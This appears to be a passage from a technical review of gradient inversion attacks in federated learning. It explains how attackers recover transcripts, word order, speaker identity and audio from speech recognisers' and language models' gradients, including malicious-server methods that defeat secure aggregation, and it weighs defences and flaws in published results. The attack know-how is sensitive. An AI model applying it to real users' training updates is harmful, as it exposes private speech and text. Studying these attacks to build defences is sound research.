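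A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and applies the same layers to each patch, much as DeepSpeech does with frames. So reusing layers does not by itself stop a determined attacker, though Dang and colleagues gave it as the reason masks are hard to infer. Scheliga and colleagues used a setting that was easy for the attacker, with untrained networks, known labels and a single training step. Their scores fell with larger batches, since every picture has its own masks, and dropped below 0.6 on a smaller Vision Transformer with batches of four or more and a dropout rate of at least 0.5.

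The approach also works on text. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that used dropout and started from pretrained weights. On the largest version of RoBERTa (355 million weights), their attack scored 7 out of 100 for recovering the words of a single sentence when it ignored the dropout masks, and 74 when it learned them. Raising the dropout rate did not work as a defense, because a rate of 0.4 made a smaller model useless while the attack still recovered much of the text.

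Valadi and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical about attacks on images, accept that dropout is not a reliable defence and switched it off in their own tests.

Neither mask-learning attack has a version for speech recognisers like DeepSpeech, and adapting one would not be straightforward. Both rely on second derivatives, which CTC made impractical for Dang and colleagues. The random search they used instead would have to find the dropout masks as well as the recording. DeepSpeech used dropout on every layer except the last. For a 1.2-second recording, a layer of about 2,000 units has around 120,000 on/off mask values across the 59 frames, compared with 1,500 values in the recording itself. The 60,000 gradient values matched in the original search would no longer be enough to determine the unknowns. An attacker would have to use the rest of the 47 million, which would slow each of the millions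 of trials.

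## Recovering the spoken words

In speech recognition, the training label is the transcript, so an attacker who recovers the labels from a recogniser's gradient knows what the person said without reconstructing any sound. An image classifier's labels are categories such as "cat", from which an attacker learns little about the photograph's owner.

The attack that identified speakers needed the correct transcript. Six months later, the same six researchers found a way to recover the words. In *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training*, Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021) attacked a speech recogniser made of two networks. The encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, and the decoder writes the transcript one word piece (a common word or a fragment of a rarer one) at a time. Before each piece, an attention mechanism gives the decoder a context vector, a weighted average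 of the encoder's vectors that summarises the relevant stretch of sound.

The decoder predicts each piece of the transcript from a vocabulary of about 16,000, using the same training loss as an image classifier. A transcript of eight pieces therefore affects the gradient much as a batch of eight labelled images would.

### A minus sign for each word

The decoder's last layer takes a list of internal values and computes a score for every item in the vocabulary. Its weight gradient is the product of two matrices:

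ΔW = HᵀG

H and G each have one row for each piece of the transcript. A row of H contains the decoder's internal values when it predicted that piece, and the matching row of G contains the error signals for the whole vocabulary. As in an image classifier, the error signal is negative only for the correct piece, where it equals the model's probability for that piece minus 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, "play", "stop", "jazz" and "news", and someone says "play jazz". If the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first word, the first row of G is (−0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). If the probabilities for the second word are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the second row is (0.2, 0.1, −0.5, 0.2). Anyone who saw G could identify the two words from the positions of the negative entries.

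The attacker sees only the product. If the internal values were (1, 2, 0) at the first word and (1, −3, 1) at the second, the gradient is:

| | play | stop | jazz | news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | −1.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

An older rule for image classifiers picks out every column with a negative entry. It works well when the internal values cannot be negative, as in many image networks. The speech model's internal values could be negative, so the signs are no longer a reliable guide. For example, the column for "news" contains a −0.4 although nobody said that word.

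The gradient still reveals the length of the transcript. Row 2 is twice row 1 minus five times row 3, so only two of the three rows are independent. The number of independent rows, called the rank, equals the number of pieces in the transcript, as long as the transcript has fewer pieces than both the number of items in the vocabulary and the number of internal values in the layer. In models that output text, both limits are usually in the thousands.

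To find the words, the attacker tests whether adding and subtracting multiples of the rows can produce a row that is negative in a given vocabulary item's column and positive in all the others. A spoken word always passes, since some combination reproduces its own row of G. Here, row 1 minus row 3 gives (−0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), so "play" passes. Row 3 is already negative only in the "jazz" column, so "jazz" passes too. No combination works for "stop" or "news", so both fail.

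The test can also be described geometrically. Each vocabulary item is a point, and the attacker checks whether a straight line through the origin can separate that point from all the others. For a longer transcript, the points have one dimension for each piece of the transcript, and a flat surface replaces the line. The attacker can check each item with linear programming, a standard technique. An item that nobody said can occasionally pass by chance, but a spoken item can fail only because of rounding errors.

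The attacker needs the last layer's update and a list of which column belongs to which word piece, but not the model's weights or the length of the recording. The attack recovers the set of word pieces spoken, without their order or how often each was used. The rank of the update gives a hint about repetition. If the rank is six and the set has five word pieces, the speaker used one of them twice.

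### How often it worked

Dang and colleagues ran the attack on 402 LibriSpeech recordings whose transcripts had at most 50 characters, or roughly ten words. They recovered exactly the right set of word pieces for 98.8% of the recordings with an untrained recogniser, 95.5% with a partly trained one and 93.3% with a fully trained one. Nearly all the errors were extra pieces that had not been spoken. Plain gradient matching found the right set for only 1.8% of the recordings. The attack took less than five minutes per recording on an ordinary processor, compared with three to six hours on a data-centre chip for the speaker attack.

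The drop with training is small, whereas trained models have protected photographs much better. A trained recogniser is often confident in the correct piece, and at a probability of 0.999 the entry in G that reveals it is only −0.001. Rounding errors can hide an entry this small, but evidently they seldom do.

These were short sentences from audiobooks, with correct transcripts as labels. On a phone, the label is whatever text the device trains on, which may contain the recogniser's mistakes. Google's dictation training favoured rare words and names, and the attack would recover those too if Google's model had this kind of last layer and loss.

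The attack coped with several recordings at once but not with several training steps:

| What the update covers | Exact set recovered | Share of spoken pieces found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 recordings in one step | 100% | 100% |
| 8 recordings in one step | 100% | 100% |
| 2 steps with 2 recordings each | 33% | 91% |
| 4 steps with 1 recording each | 53.5% | 90% |
| 8 steps with 1 recording each | 16% | 86% |

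Dang and colleagues gave the attack the true number of word pieces in these tests. A real attacker would have to estimate it from the rank and would do worse, since that estimate was off by about eight pieces on average in the eight-step case. The 16% figure still understates the risk. After eight steps, the attack found 86% of the spoken pieces, and 93% of the pieces it named were correct. Most of the words are usually enough to tell what a sentence was about.

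### Putting the words in order

Knowing which words someone said, but not their order, is often enough to identify the topic of a sentence but not to recover a code. If someone dictates a four-digit alarm code with four different digits, there are still 24 possible orders.

To recover the order of the pieces, Dang and colleagues again used gradient matching, now on the decoder's gradient. This step requires the model's current weights. For each position in the transcript, they made up a probability for every piece in the recovered set. They also made up a context vector for each position, so the attacker did not need to know the recording's length. They adjusted both until the resulting decoder gradient resembled the real one, then chose the most likely piece at each position.

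Knowing the set made this feasible by cutting the number of values to search for from about 130,000 to 20,000. Without it, the search recovered the full transcript for 1.8% of the 402 recordings. With it, a single run recovered 51.9% word for word. Running the search up to five times and keeping the result whose gradient matched most closely raised the figure to 97.5%, with a word error rate of 1%. Each run took between ten minutes and an hour on one GPU.

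The search used no language model to prefer plausible sentences, so it should work on passwords and other unusual combinations as well as on ordinary speech. The 97.5% comes from a model with only a few steps of training, but at later stages the attack recovered about 40% of the transcripts exactly, on a smaller sample of 56 recordings. Companies usually start from a working model, so 40% is the more realistic figure for them, though it still applies to a single gradient from a single short recording.

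### Sending only part of the gradient

Engineers sometimes compress gradients to save bandwidth, either by sending only the sign of each value or by setting the smallest values to zero, which is called sparsification. Dang and colleagues tested both methods as defences, on the untrained recogniser and on an image classifier that trained on ten photographs at a time.

| What the client sends | Exact set, speech | Exact set, photographs |
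|---|---|---|
| The full gradient | 98.8% | 100% |
| Signs only | 10.4% | 0% |
| Smallest half set to zero | 88.1% | 17% |
| Smallest 90% set to zero | 86.6% | 0% |

Sending only the signs of the gradient destroys the exact relationship between the rows, so the rank and the separation test stop working. Earlier work on distributed training found that this barely reduces accuracy, but Dang and colleagues did not measure its effect on their recogniser. The protection is weaker for very short labels. If the label is a single item, every wrong item's column has the same pattern of signs and the correct item's column has the opposite pattern, so an attacker could still read the command from the signs of a keyword spotter's gradient on one recording.

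Sparsification protected the photographs but did little to protect speech. Dang and colleagues suggest that the speech recogniser's gradient may already be close to sparse. With a vocabulary of 16,000 items, an untrained model gives each wrong item a probability of about 0.00006, while the error signal for the correct item is close to −1. Discarding the smallest values therefore mostly removes the gradient columns for words that were not spoken.

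A device could also withhold the last layer's gradient, but this may not be enough. On image classifiers, *GDBR* (2024) recovered labels from the gradients of earlier layers, though less well the further those layers were from the output.

### Why the two speech attacks do not join up

The speaker attack needs a transcript, which the label attack could supply, but as published they work on different models. The speaker attack targeted DeepSpeech, which chooses from only about 30 characters, too few for the label attack. A 1.2-second recording has 59 frames, each with its own error signals, so the rank can no longer show the length. DeepSpeech's CTC loss also removes the single minus sign that the label attack relies on. It credits every timing that spells the transcript, so a letter and the blank can both have negative error signals in the same frame.

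With the encoder-decoder model, the word-order search recovers context vectors, but the speaker attack identifies people from the MFCCs that enter a recogniser. To identify the speaker, the attacker would have to extend the search back through the encoder and guess the recording's length. This model's loss does have usable second derivatives, so ordinary gradient matching is possible in principle, and knowing the transcript would make it easier. Dang and colleagues did not try this.

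### What attacks on language models add

The decoder of a speech recogniser is similar to a language model because both predict the next word piece from the previous ones, but the decoder also uses the audio. Researchers have attacked language models much more than recognisers since 2021, and some of their methods should also work on recognisers.

*FedSpy-LLM* (2026) points out that in next-word prediction, the input text also serves as the label. The same is true of a transcript in a recogniser's decoder, which reads the earlier pieces while it predicts the next. Many models store a table with one row of weights, called an embedding, for each input word. Where a recogniser keeps this table separate from its last layer, an attacker can list the transcript's words by finding the rows with non-zero gradients, without any separation test.

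Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, built sentences from such a list using the language model's next-word predictions. They recovered a large part of one sentence from batches of up to 128 sentences. They also found that a company can block the attack with little loss of accuracy by starting from a public model and leaving its embeddings unchanged. Leaving the embeddings unchanged would not stop the label attack on a recogniser with a separate last layer.

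*DAGER* (2024) describes the first exact recovery of whole batches of text, again up to 128 sentences. It uses the same kind of matrix product as the label attack, but in the attention layers. The true inputs lie in a small subspace (a flat slice of the possible vectors) that the attacker can compute from the gradient there, and the attacker then checks which words' embeddings fall inside it. The check stops working once the batch has about as many word pieces as the model's internal vectors have dimensions.

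Attacks like this extend a guessed sentence one word at a time and compute the model's internal values at each step. In a language model, those values depend only on the text, but in a speech recogniser they also depend on the sound, which the attacker does not have. Only the first attention layer of a typical Transformer decoder, such as Whisper's, works on the text alone. The *DAGER* check should work there and may be enough to place words in a single transcript, but later layers would help the attacker much less.

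Other recent work suggests that a speech system's training settings may protect it less than expected. *SOMP* (2026) attacked the language model GPT-2 and recovered about 95% of the words after clients had gone through their data 10 or 20 times. *SOMP* measures words found rather than exact sentences, but its 95% is higher than the 86% that the label attack reached after eight steps. For image classifiers, *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) estimated how often each label occurred by simulating how the confidence of the client's model changes during training.

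Noise is a stronger obstacle, but the attacks are improving. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no check on each word with a gradual search for embeddings close to the right subspace. On Gemma 3, a Google language model with 4 billion weights, this search recovered more than 70% of the words at noise levels where the earlier check recovered almost none.

### Small add-on layers

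Training a large model on a device takes a lot of computation, so engineers often freeze the model and train small extra layers called adapters. The device then uploads far fewer numbers, but Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* that this did not make the data safer. They attacked adapters placed after the embedding table and between the model's layers. As in the attacks on photographs, they divided weight gradients by bias gradients to recover mixes of the adapter's inputs. They listed every vocabulary word whose embedding was a combination of those mixes, then assembled sentences and tested them the same way against the next adapter.

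On Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, the attack recovered the text of batches of up to 128 sentences almost perfectly on three datasets. On a large version of GPT-2, it failed on two of the datasets once batches exceeded 32 sentences. An adapter can leak at most as many word pieces as it has neurons in its first layer. The adapters in the main tests were wide, with half as many neurons as the model's internal vectors have values, and narrower ones leaked less.

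Compressing the update protected the text only when almost all of the adapter gradient was removed. The attack still recovered about 65% of the text when 90% of the gradient was set to zero. Setting 99.9% to zero reduced recovery to less than 5%, but the adapter could then learn little. Noise strong enough to stop the attack made the model unusable.

A recogniser with an adapter after the decoder's embedding table would probably leak its word list in the same way. The later stage of the attack is hindered because the attacker does not know the audio. Chen and colleagues say their attack does not directly apply to other methods that train only a few weights, of which LoRA is the best known. *MineGrad* (2026) proposes a separate attack for LoRA.

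### Words from a sum of updates

All of these attackers see one client's update. Averaging it with other clients' updates should hide the words, and it does against simple attacks. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), where clients trained only the last layer of a drawing classifier, a single update leaked nearly the whole set of labels. When the updates of as few as five clients were averaged, the attacker could only guess how many times each label appeared.

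*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) gets much further with the gradient of a whole language model. The attacker is an ordinary participant who sees only successive versions of the shared model and subtracts their own contribution from the change. The attacker uses the last layer's gradient to put the words in order. Apart from a background term, the gradient entries for a word are a sum of the model's internal values at every point where that word came next. The attacker can compute those values for a guessed beginning of a sentence and check which word fits. After confirming a sentence, the attacker subtracts its gradient from the total, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

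With four clients that each trained on 32 short sentences, the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 word for word and accepted no false ones. About half of the 100 were recovered only after subtraction. With 64 clients and eight very short sentences each, the share recovered fell to 43%. It approaches zero as the total amount of text grows, so the attack would not work on a round with thousands of phones. Clipping the gradient made no difference, nor did the local training settings tested, but every tested level of added noise stopped the attack. The method works best on one family of language models, and in a recogniser the unknown sound would again make the internal values hard to compute.

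A malicious server can recover each client's labels even under secure aggregation. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this from the sum of the updates with 100% accuracy. The attacker alters one layer of the model so that the last layer's inputs and outputs no longer depend on the client's data. The attacker sends each client a different version and knows in advance what internal values each version will produce, so the sum can be split into individual contributions by solving linear equations.

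Simple arithmetic then gives the number of examples with each label. Suppose the altered model assigns each of four classes a probability of 0.25 for any input, and a client trains on eight examples. The bias gradient for a class is 0.25 minus the share of examples with that label. A gradient of −0.25 therefore means that half of the examples, or four, have that label.

Wang and colleagues tested classifiers with a single training step per client. Applied to a speech recogniser, the same arithmetic would give the number of times each word occurred, but not the order. Wang and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect because it changes only one layer, but a phone would detect it if it ran the model on its own recordings before training, since the output would be the same whatever anyone said.

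## Rebuilding the sound, from one-second commands to two-minute recordings

Rebuilt audio would give an attacker more than a transcript or a speaker's name. It would add the tone of voice, the noises in the room and perhaps enough speech to clone the speaker's voice. At least four groups of researchers have reported rebuilding audio from gradients. Li and colleagues did it for one-second commands. Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2024), in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Acoustic Signals*, reported success whether the model took mel-spectrograms or MFCCs. Zeng and Rudzicz, in *How to Recover Long Audio Sequences Through Gradient Inversion Attack* (Interspeech, August 2025), reported recovering recordings as long as 139 seconds. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, used a malicious server to recover batches of spoken digits. The evidence is good for short commands but has serious gaps for long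 recordings, and the published method for long recordings probably would not work on the gradient of a whole recording.

### From a gradient to a grid

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the attacker sees the gradient of one recording. Because the recording has a single label, the attacker can work out from the gradient which of the ten commands it contains before rebuilding the sound. The rebuilt sound then adds only the voice, the manner of speaking and any background noise.

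The attacker then fills a 32 by 32 grid with made-up values and adjusts it by gradient matching to minimise

‖∇W(u′) − ∇W‖² + 0.001 × TV(u′)

where ∇W is the real gradient, ∇W(u′) is the gradient of the made-up grid u′, and TV is the total variation penalty. Li and colleagues ran 8,000 steps of this search twice for each recording and kept the better result. They set no limits on the values, because sound energies have no fixed range as pixels do.

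The attacker has 1.6 million gradient values for the grid's 1,024 unknowns, more than 1,500 for each, but most of these values are redundant. About 99% of the weights connect the model's 12,544 filter outputs to a fully connected layer of 128 units. For one recording, the gradient of each of these weights is one filter output multiplied by one error signal, so 12,672 numbers determine nearly all of the 1.6 million. With the other layers included, the gradient holds at most about 32,000 independent numbers, or roughly 30 per unknown.

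That is still plenty. The attacker could also recover all 12,544 filter outputs exactly by dividing the fully connected layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients. To reach the grid from there, the attacker would have to work back through only two layers of small filters and a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block of four. A full-sized speech recogniser passes the sound through many more layers before any comparable point.

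### From the grid to a waveform

The attacker now has to undo the pooling of frequencies into 32 bands. Suppose a band adds up the energies at three frequencies with weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the total is 4. Energies of (0, 4, 0), (2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 4) would all give that total. Li and colleagues searched for the non-negative spectrum that best fits all the bands, then used the Griffin-Lim algorithm to estimate the phase. For MFCCs, they first reversed the cosine transform and the logarithm to get an approximate mel-spectrogram.

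They measured the results on 400 commands in several ways. Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ) estimates how listeners would rate telephone speech, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) estimates how understandable speech is by cutting the original and the copy into short overlapping pieces and measuring how closely the rise and fall of loudness in one follows the other. A perfect copy scores 1, but a score of 0.8 does not mean a listener would catch 80% of the words. Li and colleagues also ran a speaker-verification model to test whether each rebuilt command still passed as the original speaker's voice.

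| What they built the waveform from | Waveform error | PESQ | STOI | Accepted as the original speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true mel-spectrogram | 0.0097 | 2.11 | 0.81 | Not reported |
| A mel-spectrogram recovered from the gradient | 0.0095 | 2.04 | 0.80 | 90.5% |
| The true MFCCs | 0.0091 | 2.10 | 0.79 | Not reported |
| MFCCs recovered from the gradient | 0.0153 | 1.39 | 0.43 | 2.5% |

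With mel-spectrograms, the recovered grid produced sound about as good as the true grid did, so nearly all of the loss in quality came from the coarse grid and the guessed phase. Li and colleagues suggest that a neural vocoder, a network trained to turn spectrograms into speech, could improve the sound. The vocoder would also add detail that was not in the gradient, as image generators do.

The waveform error, which is the average squared difference between samples, is much less useful. Li and colleagues put it below 0.001 for mel-spectrograms in their text, but their table has 0.0095, which fits the 0.0097 they got from the true grid. These numbers are hard to interpret, because silence would score 0.01 against a recording whose typical amplitude is a tenth of full scale. Griffin-Lim can also produce a wave that sounds right but doesn't line up with the original sample by sample, and the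 error is then large.

The 90.5% acceptance rate suggests that a speaker's voice remains recognisable in a rebuilt one-second command. The rate was 99.25% when Li and colleagues compared the rebuilt commands with audio made from the true grid instead of with the original recording. They did not report how often the verification model accepts two different people saying the same word as one speaker, so some of the 90.5% may be false matches. The model rejected nearly all of the distorted audio from MFCCs, so it was not accepting everything.

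The conditions favoured the attacker. The client computed one gradient from one recording, the attacker saw it without noise or averaging, and the listed layers include no dropout. Li and colleagues don't report whether they had trained the model before attacking it, which matters because training made photographs harder to recover.

### Whether MFCCs protect the sound

Li and colleagues concluded that MFCCs resist the attack better than mel-spectrograms, but Ovi and Gangopadhyay state that their attack retrieves the audio whichever features the model uses. If Li and colleagues are right, a company could gain some privacy with very little effort by changing the input features.

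The conflict is partly one of degree. Zeng and Rudzicz, who compared their own work with both attacks, report that the earlier studies got better results from mel-spectrograms than from MFCCs. The size of that difference is hard to check for Ovi and Gangopadhyay's *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Acoustic Signals*. According to the paper's IEEE listing, the organisation excluded it from distribution because its authors did not present it at the conference. The exclusion is administrative and not a finding of error.

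Stronger evidence comes from the 2021 speaker attack, in which Dang and colleagues recovered normalised MFCCs well enough to identify people. Normalised values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so if they follow a bell curve, guessing zero everywhere would give an average error of 0.8. The attack's average error was 0.25 over all 600 recordings and 0.14 on recordings of one to two seconds. A gradient can therefore reveal MFCCs, at least when the attacker knows the transcript and the recording is short. With a dropout rate of 0.3, however, the error rose to 0.81, about the same as guessing zero.

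The scale of the features probably explains much of Li and colleagues' poor result. They say they normalised their MFCCs, but they report a mean squared error of about 5,700 between the true and recovered features, a typical error of about 75. On normalised values, an all-zero grid would score about 1. They also turned the true MFCCs into fairly good audio, which requires the averages and variances that normalisation removes. They must have used the raw decibel scale at some point, and they blame that scale and its high variance for the distortion.

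Raw MFCCs can be very large. With a common scaling of the cosine transform, the first coefficient of a frame is about 11 times the average level of its 128 bands in decibels, so an average of −35 dB gives about −400. The search used Adam with a step size of 0.01, and Adam rarely moves a value by much more than its step size per step. Over 8,000 steps a value could move about 80, so a search that started near zero could not have reached −400. An error of 427 in one coefficient out of 32, with the others perfect, would produce an average squared error of 5,700. Li and colleagues don't break the error down by coefficient, so the match may be a coincidence.

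Alternatively, the model may have received normalised values, and the attacker may have recovered them but been unable to undo the normalisation, because the gradient does not contain each recording's averages and variances. Either way, the difficulty would lie in the units. An attacker could avoid most of it by measuring the usual range of each coefficient on public recordings and searching in rescaled units.

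Two other choices made MFCCs look worse. Total variation favours grids whose neighbouring values are similar. That suits a mel-spectrogram, since adjacent bands usually have similar energy, but adjacent MFCCs describe different aspects of the spectrum and need not be similar. The tests of success also differed. Dang and colleagues fed the recovered MFCCs straight into a speaker model trained on MFCCs, whereas Li and colleagues first converted them to sound, which can amplify small errors at several steps. Features of the same quality could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

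The true MFCCs gave a STOI of 0.79, against 0.81 for the mel-spectrogram, so they had not lost the information. Li and colleagues' results show that their particular search handled MFCCs badly, and a company should not rely on MFCCs as a defence. In the doctoral dissertation *A Robust Federated Learning against Cyber Intrusions*, Ovi (2024) proposed a more deliberate defence, in which clients send their gradients in a mixture of low-precision formats, and reported that it beat other defences on images, text and audio.

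### Recordings of up to 139 seconds

A sentence or a conversation produces a much larger spectrogram than a one-second command, and Zeng and Rudzicz found that gradient matching on a long spectrogram failed to converge. They attribute this to the growing number of unknowns. That number grows in proportion to the length of the recording, not exponentially as they say, but it soon becomes large. With their settings, a new frame of 128 bands starts every 512 samples, so a 35-second clip at 16,000 samples a second has about 140,000 values, close to the 150,528 of a full-size colour photograph.

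Their solution was to cut the spectrogram into segments:

1. Work out the size of the full spectrogram from the shapes of the network's weights.
2. Divide its width into equal segments, using the largest suitable divisor.
3. Fill every segment with random values and adjust all of them in parallel by gradient matching.
4. Join the segments in their original order.
5. Convert the result to a waveform with Griffin-Lim and filter out high-frequency artefacts.

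They measured success mainly by the cosine similarity between the original and recovered mel-spectrograms, where 1 is a perfect match. The sizes in this table assume 16,000 samples a second.

| Recordings, attacked one at a time | Length | Approximate number of values | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (100 clips) | 0.65 s on average | 2,700 | 0.982 |
| Commands (400 clips) | 0.98 s on average | 4,000 | 0.991 |
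| City sounds (100 clips) | 3.6 s on average | 14,500 | 0.961 |
| Common Voice, volunteers' recordings (50 clips) | 6.2 s on average | 25,000 | 0.989 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks (50 clips) | 8.6 s on average | 34,000 | 0.985 |
| The longest LibriSpeech clip | 35 s | 140,000 | 0.989 |
| The longest Common Voice clip | 139 s | 558,000 | 0.992 |

Zeng and Rudzicz kept each recording's original sampling rate, so some grids were larger than this. At 48,000 samples a second, a common rate, the grid for the 139-second clip would have nearly 1.7 million values.

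They did not report whether the words or voice were recognisable in single clips, only in clips recovered from the largest batch of each kind. They transcribed the original and recovered audio with Whisper and computed the word error rate (WER) between the two transcripts. A speaker-verification model scored how similar the voices were.

| Recordings, attacked in batches | Batch size | Spectrogram similarity | WER | Speaker similarity |
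|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 32 | 0.989 | Not reported | 0.66 |
| Commands | 32 | 0.995 | Not reported | 0.36 |
| Common Voice | 16 | 0.993 | 18.9% | 0.52 |
| LibriSpeech | 16 | 0.980 | 40.9% | 0.23 |

Most sentences would be understandable at a WER of 18.9%, but much of the meaning would be lost at 40.9%. The results varied widely between clips. The standard deviation for LibriSpeech was 39 percentage points, so some recordings were probably reconstructed almost intact and others hardly at all.

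The spectrogram similarity barely reflects these differences. The commands had the highest similarity of the four sets, yet their speaker score was little more than half that of the digits. Cosine similarity tends to be high for values in decibels because most of them have the same sign. For example, a sound with levels of −60 and −40 dB in two bands has the opposite pattern to one with −40 and −60 dB, but their cosine similarity is 0.92. A score of 0.99 on a long recording is therefore weaker evidence of an accurate reconstruction than it seems.

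The reported signal-to-noise ratios are also inconclusive. For the 139-second clip, Zeng and Rudzicz give a ratio of 40.1 dB and a waveform error of 0.023. If both numbers described the same waveform, its average power would have to be about 235, but the average power of a waveform on the usual scale of −1 to 1 cannot exceed 1. The ratio must describe something else, perhaps the spectrogram.

They also report a large improvement over earlier attacks. In their comparison on commands, Li and colleagues' method reached a spectrogram similarity of only 0.63 and a waveform error of 0.027. But Li and colleagues had reported an error of 0.0095 on the same ten words, slightly better than the new method's 0.010. The two groups used different grids and networks, so the older attack may have done badly because it was outside the setting its designers tuned it for.

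### Gaps in the published method

Matching segments separately seems to require a separate gradient for each segment, but a client that trains on a whole recording produces only one gradient. The filters in a convolutional network slide over the spectrogram, and their gradient sums the contributions from every position. The segments therefore mix in the gradient, just as the pictures in a batch do in the derivation by Bouros and Liavas.

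In the one-weight model, let one segment be the earlier input x = 3 with target t = 2, whose gradients are −3 for the weight and −1 for the constant. Let the other be x = 1 with the same target, whose gradients are −3 and −3. The client sends the totals, −6 and −4. An attacker who looks for a single segment that matches these totals finds x = 1.5 (and t = 2.75), which matches them exactly but is neither of the real inputs. If the attacker repeats the search for the other segment, it gives the same result.

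A shorter segment's gradient also has fewer entries than the full spectrogram's, so the attacker cannot subtract one from the other. The last layer of a classifier has weights for every feature of the full spectrogram, and a shorter segment has fewer features.

An attacker could instead try to match the whole clip at once, but the network that Zeng and Rudzicz used on single clips gives far fewer independent numbers per unknown than the keyword model does. Two of its four convolutional layers halve the height and width of the grid, and the last one has 12 channels, which leaves about three quarters as many features as inputs. For the 35-second clip, that is about 105,000 features. The gradients of the filters add 11,000 numbers, for a total of 116,000. That is fewer than the 140,000 unknowns, so many different spectrograms could produce the same gradient. The number of independent numbers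 equals the number of unknowns at about 11 seconds of audio.

If a two-second segment had its own gradient, there would be about 17,000 independent numbers for about 8,200 unknowns. The results would make sense if the client cut up the spectrogram, computed a gradient for each segment and sent each one separately. The attack would then be a series of attacks on short clips, which the results of Li and colleagues make plausible. Real clients have no reason to send the gradients separately, since they combine them to save bandwidth.

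The published steps leave other questions open:

- Zeng and Rudzicz state that the attacker learns the spectrogram's size from the weights of the first layer. That layer consists of twelve 5 by 5 filters, which have the same shape for a recording of any length. The last layer would reveal the size, but a network with such a layer accepts recordings of only one length.
- The segmenting rule needs a width that divides evenly. With the standard settings of the audio library they used, the 35-second clip has 1,093 frames, and 1,093 is a prime number. They presumably padded or trimmed the recording.
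- In batches, each segment is stretched to run from 0 to 1 according to its own lowest and highest values, which the attacker does not have. A pause that ranges from −80 to −60 dB and a shout that ranges from −50 to 0 dB both become 0 to 1. Joined together without the original limits, the pause would be as loud as the shout.

A more serious problem is that computing the formula for batches requires the private spectrograms the attacker is trying to recover. Besides the distance between gradients, the formula includes a "spectral loss", the squared distance between the Fourier transforms of the made-up batch and the true batch. A Fourier transform preserves distances up to a constant factor, so this term measures how far the made-up batch is from the true one.

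The formula may be a misprint for something the attacker can compute. If the software did use the true spectrograms, the batch results are not evidence of a leak. Zeng and Rudzicz's paper doesn't link to code that would settle this, whereas Dang and colleagues published their code. The formula for single clips contains no such term, so this objection doesn't apply to the 139-second recording.

Even taken at face value, the experiments did not attack a speech recogniser. They used a small image-style classifier for single clips and an encoder-decoder for batches. The encoder-decoder ends in a layer for rebuilding a grid, which is an odd design for a model trained with a classification loss. LibriSpeech recordings come with transcripts rather than class labels, and Zeng and Rudzicz don't explain what the classifier was meant to predict from them. The experiments also didn't face the obstacles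 that Dang and colleagues met, such as unknown transcripts and a loss that is hard to differentiate twice.

A valid version of the segment attack would have to recover all the segments together. Bouros and Liavas offer one possible route by showing that the inputs to a fully connected layer must lie in a small subspace that the attacker can compute from the gradient. If the 35-second clip is cut into 17 segments of about 8,200 values each, and the network begins with a fully connected layer that processes one segment at a time, the attacker has to find only 17 coefficients for each segment, or 289 in all, instead of about 139,000 values. Bouros and Liavas tested the idea on images, where it improved reconstruction in some settings, but not on audio.

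### A server that chooses the weights

A malicious server can separate the recordings in a batch in a way that Zeng and Rudzicz's honest-but-curious attacker cannot. Gong and colleagues demonstrated this with a server that changes only the values of the model's weights. Clients would probably notice a change to the model's structure.

The server gives all units in a fully connected layer the same weights but different cut-offs. Suppose three units respond when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds 1, 2 and 3. One recording gives a sum of 1.5 and another gives 2.5. The unit with the cut-off of 2 responds only to the second recording, so dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient reveals that recording's features. The server then subtracts the second recording's contribution from the gradient of the unit with the cut-off of 1, which leaves the features of the first recording. Recordings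 whose sums fall between the same two cut-offs stay mixed, so a layer with more units can separate more recordings.

This yields the values entering the fully connected layer, but the attacker still has to work back through the convolutional layers. To make this easier, the server has already filled the first of these layers with random numbers and set the later ones to pass their input through unchanged. ReLU replaces many values with zero, so there are often fewer known values than unknowns. Gong and colleagues compensate by assuming that the input is sparse, meaning that a few frequency components account for most of it. The attack looks for the input with the fewest components among all those that fit the known values. The assumption suits sound well because a vowel's energy is concentrated at a limited number of frequencies.

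On spoken digits, the attack reached an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 58.6 dB for batches of 32 recordings and 45.8 dB for batches of 64, which means typical errors of about 0.1% and 0.5% of the full range. Gong and colleagues also published the original and recovered sound files, so anyone can compare them by ear. Their work gives much firmer evidence than Zeng and Rudzicz's that batches of audio can leak, and it includes a mathematical bound on the error.

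Each digit lasts less than a second, and the model was again a small convolutional network. A client could also easily detect identical rows in a weight matrix if its software checked for them. Gong and colleagues tested several epochs of local training as well, but only on medical photographs and with batches of eight.

### Larger audio models

Companies now build most speech recognisers on transformers, the design behind Whisper, but no attack that rebuilds sound has targeted a transformer. Attacks on text transformers can check every word in a vocabulary against the gradient, but a frame of sound is made of continuous values, so there is no list of possible frames to check. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) covers Whisper and two similar models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, but it examines leakage of the speaker's traits, not the audio.

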